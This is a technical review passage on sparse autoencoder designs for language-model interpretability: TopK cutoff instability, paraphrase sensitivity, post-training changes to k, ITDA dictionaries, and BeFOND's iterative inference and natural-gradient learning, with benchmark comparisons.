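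Some latents seem to disappear between runs only because they narrowly miss the cutoff for being active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) compared attribution graphs, which estimate how changing a latent at one layer would affect the latents at the next, across TopK SAEs trained from six seeds. Rewriting one seed's graph in terms of another seed's latents reproduced 85% of the graph's squared size using all the second SAE's latents, but only 47% using just the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff closed 73% of this gap, while adding back a random 10% closed 11%.

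### Small changes in the input

The cutoff also affects how much a code changes when the text is reworded. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and measured how often a latent active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. The table shows the results for rare latents, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations. An input counts as near the cutoff if the scores of the last latent selected and the first one rejected differ by less than 0.01.

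| k | Rare latents that stay active | Inputs near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Reconstruction improved as k rose, so a researcher who judged these SAEs by error alone would choose the least reliable ones. Dictionary size hardly mattered. A latent's distance from the cutoff predicted well whether it would drop out. The paraphrase lost 94% of the latents closest to the cutoff and 0.6% of those farthest from it.

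Two things complicate these figures. A rare latent may respond to a particular word, in which case it should switch off when the word is gone. Raising k also makes latents fire more often, so the rare group doesn't contain the same latents at each k.

Huang and colleagues reduced the problem without changing the encoder's form. They added a loss term that compares each text with its paraphrase and pushes the original's active latents above their closest competitors. On new texts, the share of rare latents that stayed active rose by 8.8 percentage points, and reconstruction changed little.

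Replacing one word with a synonym can change a code substantially. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2 models and a TopK SAE on Llama-3-8B. After such a replacement, 66% to 73% of the most active latents remained among the most active. But the individual latents they tracked, chosen for very high or very low activation, never switched on or off. Deliberately chosen changes can alter much of a code without noticeably affecting the language model's own activations.

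Some of this instability comes from the language model, since a new word changes the activation before it reaches the SAE. Li avoided that problem by changing the activation directly. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, switching off one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Weakening the latent by 10% did so in 19% to 25% of cases. When switching off a latent changed the set of active latents, those that became active or inactive accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code.

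For a pair of ReLU SAEs, that share was only 5%. A ReLU latent's activation falls gradually to zero, while a TopK latent's activation jumps to zero from the cutoff value. An unrolled encoder that uses soft thresholding, as LISTA does, would also avoid these jumps, but iSAE-ME makes a hard selection at every step.

Which latents the encoder selects near the cutoff can change what a researcher concludes about them. A standard attribution graph assumes that the active latents stay the same. On one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, its median error in predicting the next layer's code was 0.739, compared with 1 for predicting no change. When Li reselected the latents using the predicted scores, the error fell to 0.121.

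The new selection gave worse predictions of the model's behavior, however. Li put the predicted codes back into the model to test how well they predicted its preference for singular or plural verbs. The average error was 0.285 with the new selection, 0.146 with the old one and 0.237 for predicting no effect. The latents that entered and left the selection changed the reconstruction by more than the activation changed, and a change in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct canceled the excess. This test covered one task and one pair of SAEs.

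None of these studies tested an iterative encoder, and there seems to be no published comparison of iterative and one-pass designs under noise or paraphrasing. The result is also hard to predict. In the "animal", "dog" and "cat" example, "cat" scores 0.6 and "animal" 0.5 at the first step, so a small shift could reverse their order. By the fourth step, "cat" is at 0 and "animal" is still at 0.5, so a small shift is much less likely to do so. But a five-step encoder also selects latents five times, and a change in an early selection affects all the later scores. Running iSAE and iSAE-ME on the same paraphrases would show which effect is stronger.

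### Changing k after training

In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) made TopK SAEs less dependent on their training k by adding two penalties that act before the TopK selection. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on three vision networks, with k set to 32, 64 or 128.

The first penalty is the sum of the activations that TopK rejects. The second is the ratio ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂, where a is the vector of activations before selection. This ratio is 2 for four equal activations and 1 for a single one, whatever their size, so reducing it concentrates the code in fewer latents. Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects at least once in the training batch. In one SAE, the first penalty left 2,514 dead latents without this restriction and 40 with it.

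When Jacquier and colleagues changed k after training, the penalties helped in different ways. Above the training value, the ordinary SAE's error rose, while both penalties kept it almost flat. With the penalties, the extra latents therefore did no harm but added no useful detail. Below the training value, only the ratio penalty reduced the error, and its advantage grew as k fell.

The ratio penalty also put more information about an image's class into the strongest latents. For CLIP with k = 64, Jacquier and colleagues averaged a classifier's accuracy over codes cut to between 1 and 32 latents. With the penalty, this average rose from 0.601 to 0.725, while accuracy with the full code stayed at about 0.82. Both penalties generally made the images that activate a latent more similar to one another, and the rejected-activation penalty had the larger effect. All these SAEs had one-pass encoders.

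Matching pursuit allows the number of active latents to be chosen after training, but an unrolled TopK-style encoder doesn't. iSAE-ME applies k at every step, and S was trained to correct codes with 40 active latents. Changing k after training would therefore change the input to every later step as well as the final selection. Nelson and colleagues did not test such a change. One option would be to keep 40 latents in the first four steps and change k only in the last.

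## Can the learned encoder be removed altogether?

A matching pursuit SAE has no encoder weights of its own. Two other methods also infer codes directly from the dictionary. Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA) builds its dictionary by copying a model's activations, which takes very little compute, but it is less accurate than a good SAE. BeFOND learns its dictionary by giving each latent a probability and letting the latents compete. It takes longer to train than an SAE but found known features more accurately.

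### Atoms copied from activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary without gradient descent. They start with the most frequent activations and then apply three operations to each new activation x:

1. Encode x by matching pursuit with a fixed number of steps.
2. Measure the squared error of the reconstruction.
3. If the error is above a threshold τ, scale x to unit length and add it to the dictionary.

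A lower τ gives a larger dictionary and better reconstruction. Suppose the dictionary contains only (1, 0), the encoder takes one step, and τ is 0.3. The activation (0.6, 0.8) has a squared error of 0.64, which is above τ, so the activation is added to the dictionary as a new atom. The next activation, (0.8, 0.6), has a score of 0.96 with the new atom. Its squared error is 0.08, which is below τ, so the dictionary doesn't grow.

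An activation usually contains many features, so copying it can merge them into one atom. If "red" is (1, 0) and "ball" is (0, 1), a red ball has the activation (1, 1), and its atom (0.71, 0.71) represents both. Gradient descent could later turn that atom toward one of the features, but ITDA never revises an atom. Matching pursuit would keep choosing the merged atom for red balls even if "red" and "ball" later got their own atoms.

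An advantage is that every atom has a label, the token and text it came from. In a dictionary for Llama-3.1 70B, the atom taken from the token "surprising" responded to expressions of surprise. But the labels can mislead. Another atom, taken from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, responded to offers of help, especially to students. Leask and colleagues chose these examples by hand.

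The labels also allow comparisons between models with different activation spaces, by counting how many text positions two dictionaries share. This measure matched corresponding layers in separately trained copies of GPT-2 small with 88% accuracy and in copies of GPT-2 medium with 89%, compared with 87% and 78% for the next best method.

Leask and colleagues say that training an ITDA takes about 1% of the time and data needed for an SAE. The data figure fits their main experiments, in which ITDAs used 1.2 million tokens and SAEs used hundreds of millions. On GPT-2 small, an ITDA took 8 minutes to train and an SAE took two to eight hours, so the time was closer to 2–7% of an SAE's. They also trained ITDAs for Llama-3.1 70B and 405B on one consumer GPU, using a million activations they had already collected. Encoding by matching pursuit remains slow, so less time is saved overall if a researcher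 then encodes a large amount of text.

In substitution tests on two Pythia models, ITDAs generally recovered more of the loss than ReLU SAEs but less than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B they did substantially worse than SAEs. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because the ITDAs had already reached their best performance.

The threshold rule may be part of the problem. It uses the absolute squared error, so an activation ten times as long as another has 100 times the error for the same relative mismatch. Unless the activations are normalized first, unusually long ones will fill much of the dictionary, even though length has little effect on Gemma's output.

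ITDAs also did worse than TopK SAEs on interpretability tests, though they often did about as well as ReLU SAEs. Leask and colleagues see more use for ITDAs on very large models, or in studies that need many dictionaries, and don't recommend them as a general replacement where public SAEs exist.

### How BeFOND infers a code

BeFOND, from Vafaii and colleagues, extends a framework called FOND, which Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2025), in *Brain-like Variational Inference*, introduced to derive rules for inference in neural systems. As in the wet-lawn example, features are either on or off and activations are noisy. For each latent, BeFOND keeps a probability rᵢ that the feature is on, stored as the log-odds uᵢ = ln(rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ)). With noise of variance 1 in every dimension, the log-odds change at the rate

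dᵢ·x − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ) rⱼ − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰), with the sum over all j other than i

The four terms have different jobs:

- dᵢ·x is the ordinary one-pass score, the evidence for the feature in the activation.
- ½‖dᵢ‖² is the score that an atom must exceed before adding it to an empty reconstruction reduces the squared error.
- The sum produces explaining away. A latent that is probably on lowers the log-odds of latents with similar atoms, and raises those of latents whose atoms point partly the opposite way.
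- The last term pulls the log-odds back toward a reference value uᵢ⁰, with a strength β.

The reference starts at a learned value that gives most latents a low probability. In the experiments, BeFOND replaces it with the current log-odds after every step, so the pull toward the reference is zero or close to zero, and β mainly controls the step size.

In this example, the atoms are a = (3, 0) and b = (1.8, 2.4), and the activation is (3, 0), which is atom a alone. Each latent starts with a probability of 10%, and β is 1.

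| Step | Change in log-odds of a and b | Probability of a | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | +3.96, +0.36 | 85% | 14% |
| 2 | +3.76, −3.71 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Both latents gain at the first step because b partly matches the activation. By the second step, a is probable enough to suppress b. Without the competition term, b would gain 0.9 at every step, and its probability would pass 50% at the third.

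The final probabilities are overconfident. Under the model's own assumptions, the exact probabilities are 89% for a and 2.5% for b. Because the reference moves, BeFOND counts the same activation as new evidence at every step, which Vafaii and colleagues note is not ordinary Bayesian updating. They prove that a version with a fixed reference ends up closer to the exact probabilities, on average, than any encoder that uses a single projection per latent. The proof requires limited overlap between atoms and doesn't cover the moving reference used in the experiments.

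BeFOND's latents also have no adjustable strength. An atom's length sets how much its feature contributes whenever it is on. In the Gemma tests, BeFOND sets probabilities of 0.5 or less to zero and keeps the rest, so every active latent has a value between 0.5 and 1 before a final rescaling by atom length. The code can therefore hardly distinguish a strong occurrence of a feature from a weak one.

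### Learning rare features

BeFOND uses natural gradients for both inference and learning. Ordinary gradient descent measures a step by how far the parameters move, natural gradient descent by how much the resulting probability distribution changes. During inference, this removes a factor of rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) from the log-odds update. For a latent with a probability of 0.1%, that factor would make the update about a thousand times smaller.

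For the dictionary, natural gradient descent gives the rule

change in D = η(⟨xrᵀ⟩ − DE)P⁻¹

Here η is the learning rate, and ⟨xrᵀ⟩ is the batch average of each activation times its latents' probabilities. The matrix E records how often each latent is on (its diagonal) and how often each pair is on together (its other entries). P is the same kind of matrix, computed from the reference probabilities. Leaving out P⁻¹ gives ordinary gradient descent.

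In the simplest case, a single latent is on for a fraction p of inputs. Its atom receives a useful signal only on those inputs, so ordinary gradient descent corrects it at the rate ηp. Multiplying by P⁻¹ divides this rate by p, so it becomes η however rare the feature is. Vafaii and colleagues prove that this holds for a whole dictionary if E equals P and the codes stay fixed during the update.

In the artificial data, the most common feature could be on for 40% of inputs and the rarest for 0.05%, a ratio of 800. Ordinary gradient descent would then take at least 800 times as long in its slowest direction as in its fastest. Adam, the optimizer used to train many SAEs, partly corrects this imbalance by rescaling each parameter's updates, but in a simplified analysis with known codes it still leaves a ratio of at least 28.

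The theorem concerns how fast the dictionary approaches the best dictionary for the current batch, which isn't the best one overall. A feature that is on for 0.05% of inputs occurs about once in a batch of 2,048. Its atom would move toward that one activation, including any noise and other features that the code didn't account for. A small learning rate can average these errors out, but it also slows learning. The rule also can't help a feature whose latent never becomes probable.

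### Results with known features

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for each true feature. The original benchmark used 4,096. The table gives averages over three training runs. Rare F1 covers the least frequent quarter of the features.

| Design | MCC | Firing F1 | Rare F1 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
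| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.583 | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| ReLU | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.524 | 149 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 | fewer than 1 |

The one-pass baselines in this table are weak because about half of JumpReLU's latents and almost a third of Matryoshka's were dead. With better training recipes, which revived dead latents and changed the target L0, JumpReLU reached an MCC of 0.861 and Matryoshka a rare F1 of 0.846. BeFOND still had the best result on every score, but by a much smaller margin. The improved baselines had one training run each.

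Matching pursuit did far better here than in the original benchmark, where its features were poor. This supports the idea that the narrow dictionary partly caused the poor result.

Vafaii and colleagues used 4,096 latents and increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions. BeFOND's MCC was 0.81 with 1,536 dimensions and 0.80 with 384. JumpReLU, the best one-pass design at both sizes, scored 0.74 and 0.71, but only 0.56 with 256 dimensions. Matching pursuit did worse than the newer one-pass designs at 768 dimensions but better at 256, where its MCC was 0.68. BeFOND's settings differed between sizes, so its results partly reflect tuning.

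Removing competition between latents hurt most where features overlapped most. With 256 dimensions, MCC was 0.281 without interaction between latents and 0.686 with suppression. When latents could only encourage one another, almost the whole dictionary became active and MCC was 0.283. Each figure comes from one training run, but the differences are very large. MCC depends only on the atoms, so removing competition during inference must have made the learned dictionary worse, not just the codes.

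The evidence for the learning rule is less clear. With natural gradients for both inference and learning, BeFOND reached an MCC of 0.500 after 1,000 updates. Two versions that used an ordinary gradient for learning, one of which also used it for inference, were still below 0.500 after 100,000 updates. But ordinary gradient descent is a poor baseline, since mean-field inference with Adam reached 0.784. The versions also differed in learning rate, atom length and limits on the starting probabilities.

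These data contain features of varying strength, which BeFOND's on-or-off latents cannot represent well. Neither MCC nor F1 penalizes this.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

To test BeFOND on a language model, Vafaii and colleagues trained it and three baselines on 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They first whitened the activations with a linear transformation that makes the dimensions uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. The table shows the results for 524,288 latents, with BeFOND running ten inference steps. Gemma Scope is a public set of JumpReLU SAEs trained without this whitening.

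| Design | Training tokens | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.817 | 0.827 |
| Matryoshka | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.813 | 0.743 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.773 | 0.814 | 0.748 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.786 | 0.685 |
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.811 | 0.756 |

BeFOND's strongest result is on RAVEL, where it scored 0.079 higher than the best one-pass baseline trained on the same data. This gap is about 20 times the smallest reliable gap in Chanin's audit. Both the cause and isolation scores improved, and BeFOND had the highest RAVEL score at every dictionary size tested.

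In one-latent probing, the lead of 0.015 is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.002 between training runs. But it shrank to 0.002 when Vafaii and colleagues scored the same probes by AUC, which measures how well they rank examples (0.805 for BeFOND against 0.803 for BatchTopK). At 16,384 latents, BeFOND's AUC was lower than BatchTopK's, at 0.781 against 0.798. Codes that barely record a feature's strength would have this effect, because they give a classifier little to rank examples by.

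BeFOND's lead over Gemma Scope also depends on dictionary size. Gemma Scope was ahead by about 0.001 with 16,000 latents. With 65,000, the best Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.779 and BeFOND 0.776. With 131,000, BeFOND led by 0.785 to 0.781. From 16,000 to 524,000 latents, BeFOND's one-latent accuracy rose by 0.018, while that of BatchTopK and Matryoshka rose by about 0.006 each. BeFOND used different settings at the largest size, so the extra latents may not account for all of its improvement.

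BeFOND matched the largest Gemma Scope dictionary's one-latent score after about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. BatchTopK and Matryoshka also matched Gemma Scope with 50 million tokens of whitened activations, so most of this thousandfold difference isn't due to BeFOND, and the fair comparison is 6 million tokens against at most 50 million. Vafaii and colleagues also used 500 million tokens to compute the whitening transformation.

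### Is iteration enough?

The mean-field baseline shows that iteration alone does not explain BeFOND's results. Like BeFOND, it gives each latent a probability, updates the probabilities repeatedly and treats the latents as independent given the activation, but it learns the dictionary with Adam. With 20 inference steps, it scored below both BeFOND and the one-pass SAEs.

This control's RAVEL score at the largest size varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.029, and training needed safeguards that could skip up to about a fifth of recent batches. Its one-latent accuracy equalled its AUC at every dictionary size. That would happen if its codes recorded only whether a latent was on, while BeFOND's kept some of the probabilities, so how the codes were read out could account for part of the gap in probing. The conclusion doesn't depend on the largest size, though,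 because BeFOND also did better with 131,000 latents, scoring 0.785 in one-latent probing and 0.816 on RAVEL, against 0.754 and 0.734 for mean-field inference.

More inference steps didn't reliably help BeFOND either. Probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps, while RAVEL scores generally improved with longer inference. The learning rule is a plausible source of the remaining advantage, but Vafaii and colleagues ran their ablations only on artificial data. Training BeFOND's dictionary with Adam would test this on Gemma.

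### Missing measures and cost

Vafaii and colleagues report no reconstruction error, substitution KL or L0 for BeFOND on Gemma, so these results don't show how well its codes preserve the model's predictions. The missing L0 also makes the feature scores harder to compare, because such scores can increase with L0. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 524,288 latents, one-latent accuracy rose from 0.713 at an L0 of 22 to 0.774 at 227, and RAVEL rose from 0.614 to 0.756. The BatchTopK baseline had a target L0 of 800, and BeFOND's L0 could have been lower or much higher.

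BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK to train on the same number of tokens. With 524,288 latents on eight H200 processors, BeFOND took 989 seconds per million tokens and BatchTopK took 70. BeFOND therefore saves data but not computing time. At those rates, the 6 million tokens it needed to match Gemma Scope would take about 1.6 hours, while BatchTopK's entire run of 50 million tokens would take about one hour.

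Repeated inference may not account for most of the training time. The mean-field baseline ran 20 steps per input and took 78 seconds, while BeFOND averaged about 16 steps. The dictionary update and the separate fitting of the starting probabilities probably explain much of the difference in training time, although the two methods ran on different software. After training, only the inference steps remain. Each step takes about as much compute as two one-pass encodings, so ten steps take roughly 20 times as much as a one-pass encoder.
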